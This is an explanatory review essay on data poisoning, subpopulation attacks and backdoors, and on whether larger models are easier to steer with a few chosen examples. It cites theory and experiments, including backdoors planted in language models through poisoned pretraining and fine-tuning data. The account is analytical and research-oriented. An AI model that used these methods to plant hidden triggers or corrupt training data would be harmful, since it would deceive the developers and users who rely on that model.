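# How Small Amounts of Chosen Training Data Influence a Model, and Whether Larger Models Are Easier to Influence

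## The question and the terms it depends on

Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from training examples, so whoever supplies some of those examples has some influence over the result. Security researchers have long studied how a few deliberately chosen examples can steer a model. A newer question is whether large models are easier to steer this way than small ones. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) studied groups of users who coordinate changes to their own data. In their remarks on future work, they leaned towards yes, writing that prior work suggests people's power to sway a model with "small amounts of data scales with model complexity". Since the effects on a small language model were already stark, they expected a larger one to give "similarly interesting results".

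The sentence cites only *Fragile Giants* (2024), in which Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues put deliberately wrong labels into the training data of classifiers of several sizes and found that, on average, the larger ones lost more accuracy on the targeted group of inputs. The largest of their image models had 45 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than a current chat assistant has. Karan and colleagues also compared a simple linear model, which barely reacted to a group's efforts, with a language model, which reacted strongly. But the two experiments used different data sets and tasks, and the groups changed their data in different ways, so the comparison cannot show that the complexity of the model made the difference. The claim may still be right, but that depends a good deal on what "small amounts" and "complexity" mean, and on what else changes when the model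 grows.

### How a model learns from examples

A training set is a list of examples, each typically an input together with the output that the developer wants for it. For a spam filter the inputs are emails and the outputs, known as labels, are "spam" and "not spam". The model itself is a formula with a great many parameters in it. Training starts from some setting of the parameters, either random or taken over from an earlier model. The training program runs a small batch of examples through the formula and computes a loss, a number that is higher the worse the model's outputs fit the labels. It then shifts every parameter slightly so as to bring the loss down. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, write this step as

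θ_new = θ_old − η ∇ℓ(batch, θ_old)

where θ stands for the parameters, ℓ for the loss, ∇ℓ for the direction in which the loss rises most steeply, and η for the size of the step. The program repeats the step for batch after batch, often going through the whole training set several times. Nothing in it checks whether a label is true. An example with a wrong label enters the calculation on the same terms as one with a right label, and the finished model reflects how all these small shifts add up.

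The question concerns three kinds of model. A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories and gives each category a probability. A recommender ranks songs, films or products for a user based on what that user and others have rated or played. A language model, the kind behind today's widely used chat assistants, learns to predict missing or following pieces of text, called tokens. Developers usually build a language model in two stages. Pretraining is long and uses very large amounts of general text, and fine-tuning is shorter and uses a smaller, chosen set of text.

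The categories overlap, which causes some confusion. A developer can add a final layer to a pretrained language model and train it to classify texts. Karan and colleagues trained such a model to assign résumés to ten jobs, and Gupta and colleagues trained one to label internet comments as toxic or harmless. Both "language models" pick a label from a short list and generate no text.

### Changing the examples on purpose

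Data poisoning means changing or adding training examples to make the trained model behave as an attacker wants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known case to 2006 and describes an early attack on spam filters. The attackers added long runs of words from ordinary email to their spam. A filter trained on these messages learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to reject legitimate email. This kind of attack makes the model worse for all its users, and the model's operator soon notices.

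Label flipping is a form of poisoning that gives training inputs wrong labels without changing the inputs. For example, a shopkeeper could get friends to report a rival's normal newsletter as spam, which mislabels the emails but leaves their text unchanged.

A subpopulation attack aims to make a model err on one group of inputs while its overall accuracy stays about the same. For example, an attacked comment filter might start to hide harmless remarks about one religion but handle every other comment as before. Jagielski and colleagues, who introduced the term, describe the target group with a filter function, a rule that returns 1 for inputs in the group and 0 for all others. In one of their experiments, adding 126 examples to the training data raised the error rate on one group of photographs to 74%, while accuracy on the remaining photographs changed little. In another, on face images,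 12 examples raised the error rate on a group to 40%.

A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as a phrase, a character or a patch in an image. For example, a door camera with a backdoor might recognise the residents correctly but also admit anyone who wears a particular badge. A subpopulation attack needs no trigger or other action after training, because it makes the model err on ordinary inputs.

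Researchers measure success differently in the two cases. For backdoors they report the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the model does what the poisoned data were meant to teach. For subpopulation attacks they report target damage:

target damage = (accuracy on the group after clean training) − (accuracy on the group after poisoned training)

A larger model can show more target damage than a smaller one simply because it was more accurate after clean training. A model that classifies 95% of a group correctly has more accuracy to lose than one that classifies 60% correctly. Reporting the accuracy after poisoning as well removes most of this ambiguity.

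Research on algorithmic collective action studies the same techniques, with a group of users coordinating changes to their own data to steer a model trained on it. Some social-media users, for example, share screenshots of harmful posts instead of the posts themselves, so that the ranking system does not count the attention in the posts' favour. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) traces the idea to earlier work on "data leverage", which includes data strikes, where users withhold their data. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues gave it a mathematical form in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023). They call their approach "decidedly not adversarial" because the people involved are legitimately pursuing their own interests, but they acknowledge that it is technically close to data poisoning. The resemblance is very close in their main experiment, where a group of freelancers plants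 an unusual mark in résumés so that the platform's classifier will connect the mark with a skill the group has chosen. A security researcher would call the mark a trigger and the learned connection a backdoor.

Karan and colleagues object to the usual terms "attackers" and "defenders" because they imply that the system deserves defending. They concede that people with worse motives could use the same insights. The objection seems fair, since a fraudster and a group of underpaid couriers may make the same change to the data and so cause the same update to the parameters. "Poison" and "attack" are technical terms in this literature and do not establish who is in the right.

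### Three meanings of "a small amount"

An amount of data can be small as a count, as a share of the whole training set, or as a share of the group that the changes are about. Researchers use all three measures, and an amount that is very small by one can be large by another.

A hypothetical review site trains a classifier to tell genuine reviews from fake ones. It has a million reviews, and 300 of them are about the town's Ethiopian restaurants. A competitor gets 200 of those 300 labelled as fake. The table compares this case with three variants.

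| Invented case | Labels changed | Share of all reviews | Share of the target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million reviews, 300 in the group | 200 | 0.02% | 67% |
| 10 million reviews, still 300 in the group | 200 | 0.002% | 67% |
| 10 million reviews, 3,000 in the group | 200 | 0.002% | 6.7% |
| 1 million reviews, a different group of 400,000 | 20,000 | 2% | 5% |

In the first case, the wrong labels are few in number and a tiny share of all reviews, but they are a clear majority within the group. If a model treats these restaurants as a separate category, most of its evidence about them is now wrong. The last case has a hundred times as many wrong labels, but 95% of the group's labels are still right.

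Published experiments differ in the same way. Gupta and colleagues set the strength of an attack by α, the ratio of poisoned to clean examples in the target group, so an attack on a group of n examples flips αn/(1 + α) labels. Half the group has wrong labels at α = 1, and two thirds at α = 2. One of their groups contains 314 of 269,037 comments, and an attack on it at α = 2 flips about 209 labels, or 0.08% of the data. The same α applied to their largest group of face images, 60,026 out of 162,770, flips about 40,000 labels, which is a quarter of the training set and not a small amount of data. The 209 comments are small in number and as a share of the training set, but not as a share of their group.

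Hardt and colleagues also use the letter α, but for the share of the whole population that takes part. In their résumé experiment, a fraction of one per cent was enough, fewer than a hundred résumés out of almost thirty thousand. It helps the group that hardly anybody else uses the mark. Of the characters that Karan and colleagues tried, two occurred fewer than 30 times in about 25,000 résumés and two never occurred. So the modified résumés made up nearly all the training examples that contained the mark, however small their share of the total. The same holds for backdoors generally, because when a trigger is rare, almost no other training examples contradict the poisoned ones about what it means.

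Researchers usually distinguish a language model's poison count, the absolute number of poisoned examples, from its poison rate, their share of the training set. In the pretraining runs in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), 250 poisoned documents were enough. They made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion, so the same poison count gave rates that differed by a factor of more than twenty.

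### Three meanings of "complexity"

Model size is the number of parameters in a model. Gupta and colleagues used three image models, with 11, 26 and 45 million parameters. A year later, Souly and colleagues' largest model had nearly 300 times as many parameters as the largest of those three.

Capacity is the variety of input-output rules a model can fit. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, can separate two categories only with a straight boundary, so a few wrongly labelled points surrounded by correct ones hardly move it. A network with several layers can bend its boundary around them. Capacity usually grows with model size, but a developer can keep a large model from fitting every oddity in its data by penalising large parameter values or stopping training early. Gupta and colleagues write of capacity "and by extension, model complexity", and they vary the architecture and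 number of parameters. Their explanation nevertheless depends on capacity, and more exactly on memorisation, which means fitting an individual training example in a way that the rest of the data would not have produced.

General capability, or how well a model does across many tasks, depends on the quality and amount of training data as well as on size, so a recent model can outperform an older one with more parameters. Influence might also grow with capability, for a different reason. Larger models tend to need fewer examples to learn something, as Souly and colleagues point out, and a model that learns a rule from a handful of clean examples may also learn one from a handful of poisoned ones.

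The two explanations may predict different results. A model that memorises 200 wrong labels does no harm if it errs only on those 200 reviews. A subpopulation attack works only if the model also errs on new members of the group, and more capacity could in principle help a model confine its errors to the examples it has seen.

### Three comparisons

"Do larger models give way more easily?" can describe at least three experiments.

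- Comparison A: a larger model, with the same data and the same poison.
- Comparison B: the same model, with more clean data and the same poison count.
- Comparison C: a larger model and more clean data together, with the poison count fixed.

Comparison A fits a platform that replaces its classifier with a larger one and keeps training on the same users' data. Gupta and colleagues use this design. It isolates the effect of the model fairly well, but when the models are already pretrained, "the same data" covers only the fine-tuning, and a larger model may have had different pretraining. Comparison B tests the effect of dilution. Comparison C is closest to how developers build large language models, because they generally train larger models on more text. Souly and colleagues used it for their main experiment, training each model on a Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, about 20 tokens per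 parameter. They added a version of comparison B by also training their two smaller models on half and double that amount.

Some notation shows how the comparisons relate. Write S for the success of the poisoning, N for model size and D for the amount of clean data, with the poison itself fixed. In comparison C the data grow in proportion to the model (D = 20N), so the change in S as the model grows is the sum of two effects:

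dS/d(ln N) = ∂S/∂(ln N) + ∂S/∂(ln D)

Comparison A measures the first term on the right, and comparison B measures the second. If S stays level in comparison C, it may be that neither size nor clean data matters, or that larger models are easier to influence but the extra clean data cancels the difference. Comparison C alone is not enough to determine which explanation is right. A rise in S in comparison A also does not show that the largest models are the most exposed in practice, because they usually train on more data too.

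*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which clean data strengthens poison, making the second term positive. A language model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, in reply to requests that mentioned a certain name. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on those poisoned lists alone never answered in German. Another copy was fine-tuned on the same lists plus 100,000 similar ones, written without the German instruction in reply to requests that did not mention the name. This copy answered in German to 72% of prompts with the name and to none of the control prompts. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone did not produce the effect, and using twenty times as many of them raised the rate of German answers to at most 4%.

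Their proposed explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so those lists don't show the model that the German depends on the name rather than the task. Clean lists without the name supply the contrast. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and unrelated instruction data alone did not produce it. So a result on comparison B holds for a particular kind of clean data, and calling that data "more data" is too vague. The same is true of the invented review site, where ten times as many reviews can leave the restaurants' share of wrong labels at 67% or cut it to 6.7%, depending on which reviews are added.

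One design, which holds the poison rate fixed while model and data grow, fits none of the three. Souly and colleagues note that earlier work on pretraining assumed an attacker who controls a fixed percentage of the data, for example 0.1%. In their largest run, on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of the length they used. Under this design the number of poisoned documents grows with the data, so a larger model may prove easier to influence simply because it saw more of them.

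## Theory of why a few examples can steer a model and why capacity might matter

Theory can show which quantities determine how far poisoned examples move a model, and so whether model size should be one of them, whereas an experiment measures the movement only for a given set of examples and a given model. In the best-known theory of collective action, model size barely matters, and the most important factor is how rare the group's signal is in everyone else's data. The argument that capacity matters comes from separate work on memorisation, which fits with this theory less neatly than one might expect.

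### Why a rare signal lets a tiny group succeed

Hardt and colleagues consider a firm that trains a classifier on data from a large population. A share α of the people form a group and agree on a change to their data. If P₀ is the distribution of ordinary people's data and P* the distribution of what the group submits, the firm trains on the mixture

P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀

Each member changes their input from x to g(x), for instance by adding an unusual character to a résumé, and replaces their label with a target label y*. The signal set contains every input that g can produce. After training, the group's success S(α) is the share of ordinary people who would get the label y* if they made the same change to their input. Three more quantities enter the result:

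- ξ, the rarity of the signal: the share of ordinary people whose inputs already lie in the signal set.
- Δ, the strength of the competing pattern: the largest lead, on any input in the signal set, that the most likely label has over y* in the ordinary data.
- ε, the learner's distance from optimal. An optimal classifier gives each input the label that most often goes with it in P. An ε-suboptimal classifier does the same with label probabilities that are off by at most ε. At ε = 0 the classifier is perfect, and ε = 0.5 covers any classifier at all.

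The derivation is short when ε = 0. Take one input x in the signal set. All the group's copies of it have the label y*, so the weight of that combination in the training data is

P(x, y*) = αP*(x) + (1 − α)P₀(x)P₀(y*|x)

Any other label y gets its weight from ordinary people alone:

P(x, y) = (1 − α)P₀(x)P₀(y|x)

The optimal classifier outputs y* if P(x, y*) is larger than P(x, y) for every other y. Writing Δₓ for the lead of the strongest competing label at x, this happens whenever the ratio

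r(x) = ((1 − α)/α) · Δₓ · P₀(x)/P*(x)

is below 1. Success is therefore at least the probability that r(x) < 1 for an input drawn from P*. A non-negative quantity with an average of 0.05 can reach 1 at most 5% of the time, so this probability is at least 1 minus the average of r(x). In taking the average, one multiplies each term by P*(x), which cancels the P*(x) underneath, and the remaining P₀(x) terms add up to the ordinary population's share of the signal set, at most ξ. Putting the largest lead, Δ, in place of each Δₓ gives

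S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · Δ · ξ

For an imperfect learner, a larger factor takes the place of Δ:

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · K · ξ, with K = ((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε)

Suppose a job site has 100,000 profiles and 200 users form a group, so α = 0.002 and (1 − α)/α = 499. One in 10,000 ordinary profiles already contains the group's mark. Among those profiles, the most common label has a probability of 85% and the target label 5%, so Δ = 0.8. Against an optimal classifier, the group succeeds on at least 1 − 499 × 0.8 × 0.0001, or 96%, of profiles. If 1% of ordinary profiles contained the mark, the subtracted term would be almost 4 and the formula would guarantee nothing. Solving for α gives the group size that guarantees 90% success, which is about 80 people with the rare mark and 7,400 with the common one.

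The 200 members contribute only 0.2% of the profiles, but they provide about 95% of the evidence about what the mark means, because only about ten other profiles contain it.

Often people can change their inputs but not their labels. A freelancer, for example, can reformat a résumé but can't choose the category the platform assigns it. Then only the members who already have the target label plant the signal. The guarantee against an optimal classifier becomes 1 − ((1 − q)/(qα)) · ξ, where q is the target label's lowest probability on any input. On the same job site, with 200 members and the rare mark, the guarantee is 80% for q = 0.2 and only 5% for q = 0.05. The group does well when the ordinary data leave the label fairly uncertain.

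None of these formulas contains a parameter count. The only term that describes the learner is ε, and a larger model that comes closer to the optimal classifier would have a smaller ε and so a higher guarantee. Longer training did make the groups more successful in the résumé experiments. For a rare signal, though, ε makes little difference. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 on the job site lowers the guarantee from 96% to 95%. An earlier version of the formula subtracted ε/(1 − ε) as a flat penalty, which would have lowered the guarantee to 85%. Hardt and colleagues corrected the formula in 2024 after Etienne Gauthier found an error in the analysis. The correction removes most of the apparent difference in how easily good and poor learners can be steered.

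Oddly, the formula also implies that one person would be enough if nobody else uses the mark, because ξ is then zero and success is certain for any α above zero. This follows from assuming that the firm knows the exact distribution of the data. Actual training runs use a finite sample and a limited number of steps, and a single example may not move the parameters far enough. The theory leaves out how many examples a model needs before it learns a rule, and that number might well change with model size.

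Another result in the same paper bears more directly on capacity. The group wants to move the firm's model to a particular parameter setting θ*. At θ*, the ordinary data pull the parameters away with an average gradient of length g₀, and the group looks for examples that pull the opposite way with length g₁. For a convex loss, one shaped like a single bowl, the share of the data the group needs is at most g₀/(g₁ + g₀). If g₀ = 0.01 and g₁ = 0.99, that is 1%. Settings that already fit the ordinary data well have a small g₀, so the group can reach them with a small share. A model with many parameters tends to have many such settings, so there may be more behaviours that fit the ordinary data about equally well. This last step is an extrapolation, because the loss of a neural network is not convex. The version of the result for non-convex losses lets the group submit new data at every training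 step, which few real groups could do.

### How the training method and the size of the platform matter

Ordinary training counts every example equally. Some developers give extra weight to examples the model gets wrong, so that it works acceptably for minorities in the data. Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024) show in *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* that this weighting changes a group's influence. They express the change as an effective size, α_eff, which is the group's share of the total weight instead of its share of the examples.

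One method of this kind, known as JTT ("just train twice"), begins by training a deliberately weak classifier. It multiplies the weight of every example that the weak classifier got wrong by a factor λ and then trains the final model. If the weak classifier errs on a share e_C of the group's examples and a share e of all examples, then

α_eff = α · (λe_C + 1 − e_C)/(λe + 1 − e)

For a group of 5%, with λ = 20, e_C = 0.9 and e = 0.1, the effective size is 31%. A group of 20% might be large enough for even the weak classifier to learn its signal. If e_C then falls to 0.02, with the other values unchanged, the effective size is 9.5%, less than half its actual share. Ben-Dov and colleagues observed that reweighting helped small groups and hurt large ones, with the turning point at about 20% on artificial two-dimensional data and about 10% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

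A first classifier with more capacity would probably fit the group's unusual examples sooner and make fewer errors on them, so the formula would give them less extra weight.

A different method, CVaR-DRO, shifts the weights repeatedly during training, and the firm then keeps the version of the model that does best on a validation set, which is a set of examples kept separate for checking. In a test on bird photographs, a group with 30% of the training data saw its success swing between its minimum and maximum from one pass through the data to the next. When the firm picked the version with the best accuracy on a validation set that contained none of the group's data, the group had no success. So a group with 30% of the training data can still fail because of how the firm decides when to stop training.

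Ben-Dov and colleagues also point out that gradient descent favours simple patterns and tends to overlook complicated ones. A group that builds its signal around an overlooked pattern can do better than it would against an optimal classifier, which would have used that pattern. This is another reason to doubt that a better learner is always easier to steer.

The formula of Hardt and colleagues contains only shares, so 200 people among 100,000 get the same guarantee as 20,000 among ten million. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, drop the assumption of a known distribution. In their model, a group of n people has to estimate from its own data how strong the competing labels are. An estimate of a share can be off by

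R(n) = √(ln(1/p)/(2n))

where p is the accepted risk of a larger error. At p = 0.001, the margin is 1.9 percentage points for 10,000 members and 0.9 for 40,000. On invented data about cars, they compared platforms with 500,000, one million and two million users, and the same percentage of users had a stronger guarantee on the larger platforms. They conclude that platforms with many users may be more exposed to collective action.

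For planting a signal, this conclusion is about what the group can know in advance. Members need no estimates to submit the altered input with the target label. The formula guaranteed substantial influence at about 10% of users, but in the simulation slightly under 5% was enough. Absolute size affects the outcome itself when the group needs data to choose its strategy. For example, a group that wants the classifier to stop rating certain cars "excellent" does best to push whichever rating already comes second for each kind of car, which it has to find out. Setting aside the data of 2,000 members for this purpose worked well, and the resulting strategy had a better guarantee than pushing any one rating for all the cars.

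Gauthier and colleagues also derive a tighter formula than the earlier one for the case of an optimal classifier and a finite signal set. The formula treats each input in the set separately, and success rises in steps as the group's data outweighs the ordinary data on one input after another. None of these results depends on the size of the platform's model, so "larger platforms" here means platforms with more users.

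### Why an accurate learner may have to memorise

The argument so far attributes influence to a lack of contrary evidence. The argument about capacity starts from the fact that modern classifiers fit almost everything in their training data, including the mistakes. Feldman (2019) notes in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that deep-learning classifiers typically reach 95–100% accuracy on their training data even when they reach only 50–80% on new data. They can even exceed 90% accuracy on the training images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, when all the labels have been replaced with random ones.

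Older theory treated memorizing individual examples as a fault that developers should suppress. Feldman argues that it may be necessary. He models data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as one bird species photographed from one angle. Their frequencies have a long tail, meaning that a few are common and very many are rare. A training set of n examples will contain exactly one example from many of these subpopulations. If such a subpopulation has a frequency of around 1/n, learning its example's label will probably help with future cases. If it is far rarer, learning the label is useless because hardly any future cases will come up. A learner cannot tell from one example which is true, so if it ignores one-off examples to avoid the useless ones, it also misses the useful ones.

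He defines the memorisation of example i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, as

mem(i) = Pr[model outputs yᵢ for xᵢ, trained on all the data] − Pr[model outputs yᵢ for xᵢ, trained without example i]

A value near 1 means that the model gets this example right only because it was in the training set. His main theorem puts a price on failing to fit such examples:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off examples that the model gets wrong)

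Here τ₁ is, in effect, the average frequency of a subpopulation given that exactly one example of it appeared in the data. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation, and each of these that the learner does not fit adds 0.47/n to its expected error. A learner that fits none of them has an error about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner, whose error is about 15% with ten equally common classes.

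The argument also applies to wrong labels. If the label of a one-off example is more likely to be right than wrong, a good learner should still memorise it, even though it will sometimes memorise a mistake. The survey *SoK* (2023) concludes that, during training, mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable from useful examples of rare subpopulations. A poisoner can therefore hide mislabelled examples among them, but only where examples are scarce. When a subpopulation has many examples, a learner can infer the right label from the others, and Feldman notes that memorising a wrong label is then unnecessary and can be harmful.

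For images or text, where the same input almost never occurs twice, memorising an example is useful only if it also changes the predictions for similar inputs. Feldman calls this effect coupling. It occurs in classifiers that copy the label of the nearest training example and in some linear classifiers with many input features, and he thinks it probably occurs in deep networks too. Through coupling, a correctly labelled photo of a rare bird can help a model recognise the same species in other photos, but a wrong label can also cause errors on similar photos.

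There is some practical evidence that limiting memorisation lowers accuracy. Differentially private training restricts how much any single example can affect the model. Feldman cites results from 2017 in which it reached 82.7% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, against 92.8% for the same model with ordinary training. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extended the idea to inputs that combine several rare features. But the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) calls it unclear how far the theory applies beyond its special settings to more typical data sets. The theory also compares a learner with the best possible learner, not a large model with a small one. Connecting it to model size requires evidence that larger models memorise more.

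### Does memorisation grow with model size?

Larger language models generally reproduce more text from their pretraining data. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found a log-linear relationship, meaning that each doubling in size adds about the same amount of memorised text. Memorisation rose in a similar way when a passage was repeated more often in the training data or the prompt was longer. They also found that the pattern is more complicated across model families. Later work supports both findings. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports a nearly log-linear rise with size, but also that a more capable model need not memorise a larger share of its data. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), a model with one billion parameters reproduced less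 of its training text than a model with three billion trained the same way.

Other researchers measure how much a model can store. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) defines capacity as the largest amount of information a model can hold about a data set. It measures capacity by training a model on larger and larger sets of random data, which contain no pattern to learn, until the stored amount stops growing. With a similar method, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, stored about 0.785 bits of random labels per parameter, and that the total rose roughly in proportion to model size.

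That figure allows a rough check on the capacity argument. A yes-or-no label contains at most one bit, so the 209 wrong labels in one of the attacks by Gupta and colleagues would take about 270 parameters to store. Their smallest image model had 11 million parameters, enough at this rate for 8.6 million bits, and its training set had 162,770 labels, so it had room for all of them. The rate comes from a different kind of network and might be far off, but it would have to be more than fifty times too high to change that conclusion. So if the larger models were easier to poison, a shortage of storage in the smaller ones is probably not why.

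Learning speed is a better candidate. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that larger models memorise random binary sequences faster and store more of them. *TRAP* (2026) describes fine-tuning tests on models with between 70 million and one billion parameters. In one test, models of every size learned the material that had a learnable pattern and memorised the material that had none, and differed mainly in how quickly they did so. After a fixed amount of training, a large model could therefore have fitted the poisoned examples fully and a small one only partly, and more training would close the gap.

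*TRAP* also shows that differences in training settings can distort comparisons between models of different sizes. In one series, the model with a billion parameters seemed to memorise less than the one with 70 million, but the experimenters had trained it with a learning rate (the size of each training step) that was ten times smaller. The apparent reversal went away when all sizes had the same training settings. Developers routinely lower the learning rate for larger models, so comparing models as people normally train them can give the opposite result from comparing them with identical settings.

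It is still uncertain why size has this effect. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) offers one possible explanation. Weight decay is meant to discourage overfitting by shrinking all the parameters slightly at each step, but in the largest models it contributed slightly to memorisation on average.

### Spare capacity as room for a backdoor

Manoj and Blum (2021) prove a link between capacity and poisoning in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. In their setting, a true rule h* assigns each input one of two labels, and the learner picks a rule from a class H that makes the fewest errors on the training data. An attacker tries to plant a backdoor by adding examples that carry a trigger and a wrong label.

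They define memorisation capacity as follows. H can memorise k irrelevant sets on top of h* if there are k separate, non-empty sets of inputs such that, for every way of assigning one label to each set, H contains a rule that

- gives each set its assigned label, and
- agrees with h* on ordinary data with probability 1.

The memorisation capacity is the largest k for which this is possible. The rule must agree with h* on ordinary data whatever labels it gives the sets, so the sets must lie where ordinary data almost never fall. The capacity measures how many extra instructions the class of rules can hold without visibly changing how ordinary inputs are labelled.

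In one of their examples, the inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, the true label changes once, from "no" to "yes" at 0.5, and the learner may use any rule with up to five changes. Giving the opposite label to one isolated point takes two extra changes, one to enter the exception and one to leave it, so the four spare changes allow two exceptions. In general, with s changes in the true rule and up to d in the learner's rules, the memorisation capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. For linear classifiers with d input features, when ordinary data vary in only s dimensions, it is at least d − s. A spam filter that counts 10,000 words, of which ordinary emails use 9,000, would have at least 1,000 free directions, each of which could hold a backdoor. These are the rare signals that Hardt and colleagues describe, with ξ equal to zero.

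The main theorem says that a memorisation capacity of at least 1, counted over the sets that the attacker's permitted changes can produce, makes a backdoor possible. Let e be the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, and p the probability that the whole attack goes wrong. The number of poisoned examples that suffices is of the order of

m = (VC(H) + ln(1/p))/e

VC(H) is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that the rules in H can label in every possible way. The same number of poisoned examples suffices however much clean data the learner collects, so the poison rate can be arbitrarily small. This theorem concerns a much simpler kind of learner and came four years before Souly and colleagues found a nearly constant poison count in pretraining. A companion theorem shows that no such backdoor is possible if the memorisation capacity is zero. With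 a capacity of k, an attacker can plant k different backdoors at once.

The attack therefore requires excess capacity, but more of it does not necessarily make the attack easier. VC(H) is itself a measure of capacity and appears in the numerator of m, so if it rises a hundredfold, the number of examples that the proof requires rises roughly a hundredfold too. A richer class of rules contains more rules that fit all the poisoned training examples but fail to apply the trigger to new inputs, and excluding them takes more examples. The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, and the number actually needed may be far lower, so it does not prove that larger models are harder to poison. Manoj and Blum's result does not support the claim that larger models need less poison either, because the number in its only formula rises with capacity.

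In this theory, memorisation capacity depends on the data as well as the model. Linear classifiers through a fixed point have zero memorisation capacity when ordinary data fill a solid convex region with no empty directions. More varied clean data can therefore reduce the capacity available to an attacker. Developers who train larger models on more text change both factors, and the theorem does not determine which has the larger effect.

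Restricting the learner can also help against poisoning. Manoj and Blum prove that a linear classifier that must separate the data by a margin and keep its parameters small cannot fit a sufficiently poisoned training set without errors, which the developer can treat as a warning. Restriction seems to have a similar effect in practice. Gauthier and colleagues cite experiments by Cinà and colleagues in which classifiers with stronger regularisation, a penalty on complexity, generally resisted backdoors better but were slightly less accurate on clean data.

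The theorem does not cover subpopulation attacks, because a rule that mislabels ordinary inputs no longer agrees with h* on them.

### A majority vote within each group

Gupta and colleagues prove a theorem about subpopulation attacks. They model the data as a mixture of k groups and call a learner δ-local if its predictions on any training example differ by at most δ, in probability, from its predictions on a random member of the same group. When δ = 0, the learner treats all members of a group alike. If it also makes as few training errors as possible, it must give each group the label that most of that group's training examples have.

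Let γ be a group's share of the population and n the size of the training set, so that γn is the group's expected size. For δ = 0, the theorem holds that an attacker who flips 2γn of the group's labels causes misclassification with probability

1 − exp(−9γn/5)

The proof counts votes. Flipping 2γn labels produces a wrong majority if the group has fewer than 4γn members. The actual number X varies by chance around its expected value μ = γn, and a standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, limits how often it is far above that:

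Pr[X > (1 + t)μ] < exp(−t²μ/(2 + t))

With t = 3, the right-hand side is exp(−9γn/5), so the exponent comes from the chance that the group is more than four times its expected size. The formula puts the probability of misclassification at 83.5% or more when γn = 1, and above 99.999998% when γn = 10.

These probabilities are less impressive than they look, because 2γn is twice the group's expected size. In a typical training set, the attacker could flip every label in the group, so the theorem would cover a learner that has seen only wrong labels for it. At γn = 1, more than a third of training sets contain no member of the group, and the result makes sense only for the rest. The same inequality is more useful for larger groups. If the expected size is 1,000, flipping 600 labels is enough unless the group has 1,200 or more members, which has a probability below two in a hundred million. The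 attacker must still flip a majority of the group's labels.

This theorem doesn't include the parameter count either. Gupta and colleagues extend it to large models in two steps. They expect learners with a small positive δ to behave much like learners with δ = 0. They then cite studies showing that larger networks memorise more, especially unusual examples, and infer that larger networks depend more on local data. The first step seems reasonable. The second is doubtful, because memorising examples is different from treating a group's members alike, and a learner can't do both when the labels conflict. A learner with δ = 0 gives the whole group one label, so if a third of the labels are right and two thirds are wrong, it has to leave a third of them unfitted. A model that memorises everything fits them all by giving different outputs to different members of the group, so its δ is large.

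An idealised calculation shows how much depends on this. In it, an attacker flips a random share of the labels in a large group, and the calculation compares the errors that five ways of learning then make on new members of the group.

| How the model labels a new member of the group | 5% flipped | 40% flipped | 67% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a rigid rule that data outside the group determine | 0% | 0% | 0% |
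| By the majority label of the whole group | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| By the majority of the three most similar training examples | 0.7% | 35% | 74% |
| By the single most similar training example | 5% | 40% | 67% |
| By a general rule, with each flipped example memorised as an isolated exception | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The theorem captures the change from the rigid rule to the group majority, which takes more capacity and makes the attack far more damaging once most labels are wrong. Copying the most similar example takes even more memorisation, but compared with the group majority it lowers the damage at 67% poisoning and raises it at 5%. The last row also requires a great deal of capacity, but it eliminates the damage. This row is the least realistic under heavy poisoning, because a model could hardly treat two thirds of a group as exceptions unless data from outside the group strongly supported the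 correct rule. Added capacity can move a model from any of these rows to another, and the theorem does not determine which way.

Gupta and colleagues could reply that a large model divides examples into much finer groups of its own, which need not match human categories, and treats the members of each group alike. Feldman makes the same point about subpopulations. In the third row of the table, which describes a model of this kind, an attacker who flips most of the labels still does a lot of damage, though less than against a learner with one vote for the whole group. Gupta and colleagues' experiments also include very small groups that hardly reacted to poisoning, which would not be expected under a majority vote.

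Some theory suggests that large networks can be robust to wrong labels. Gupta and colleagues themselves cite a proof by Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2020) that gradient descent with early stopping is robust to label noise in overparameterised neural networks, which have more parameters than they need to fit the data. The idea is that training picks up broad patterns before it fits individual exceptions, so stopping in time lets the model learn the patterns without the mistakes. This is a serious answer to the capacity argument when a few wrong labels are scattered through the data, but it helps much less against an attacker who controls most of a group's labels, because the wrong label is then the broad pattern.

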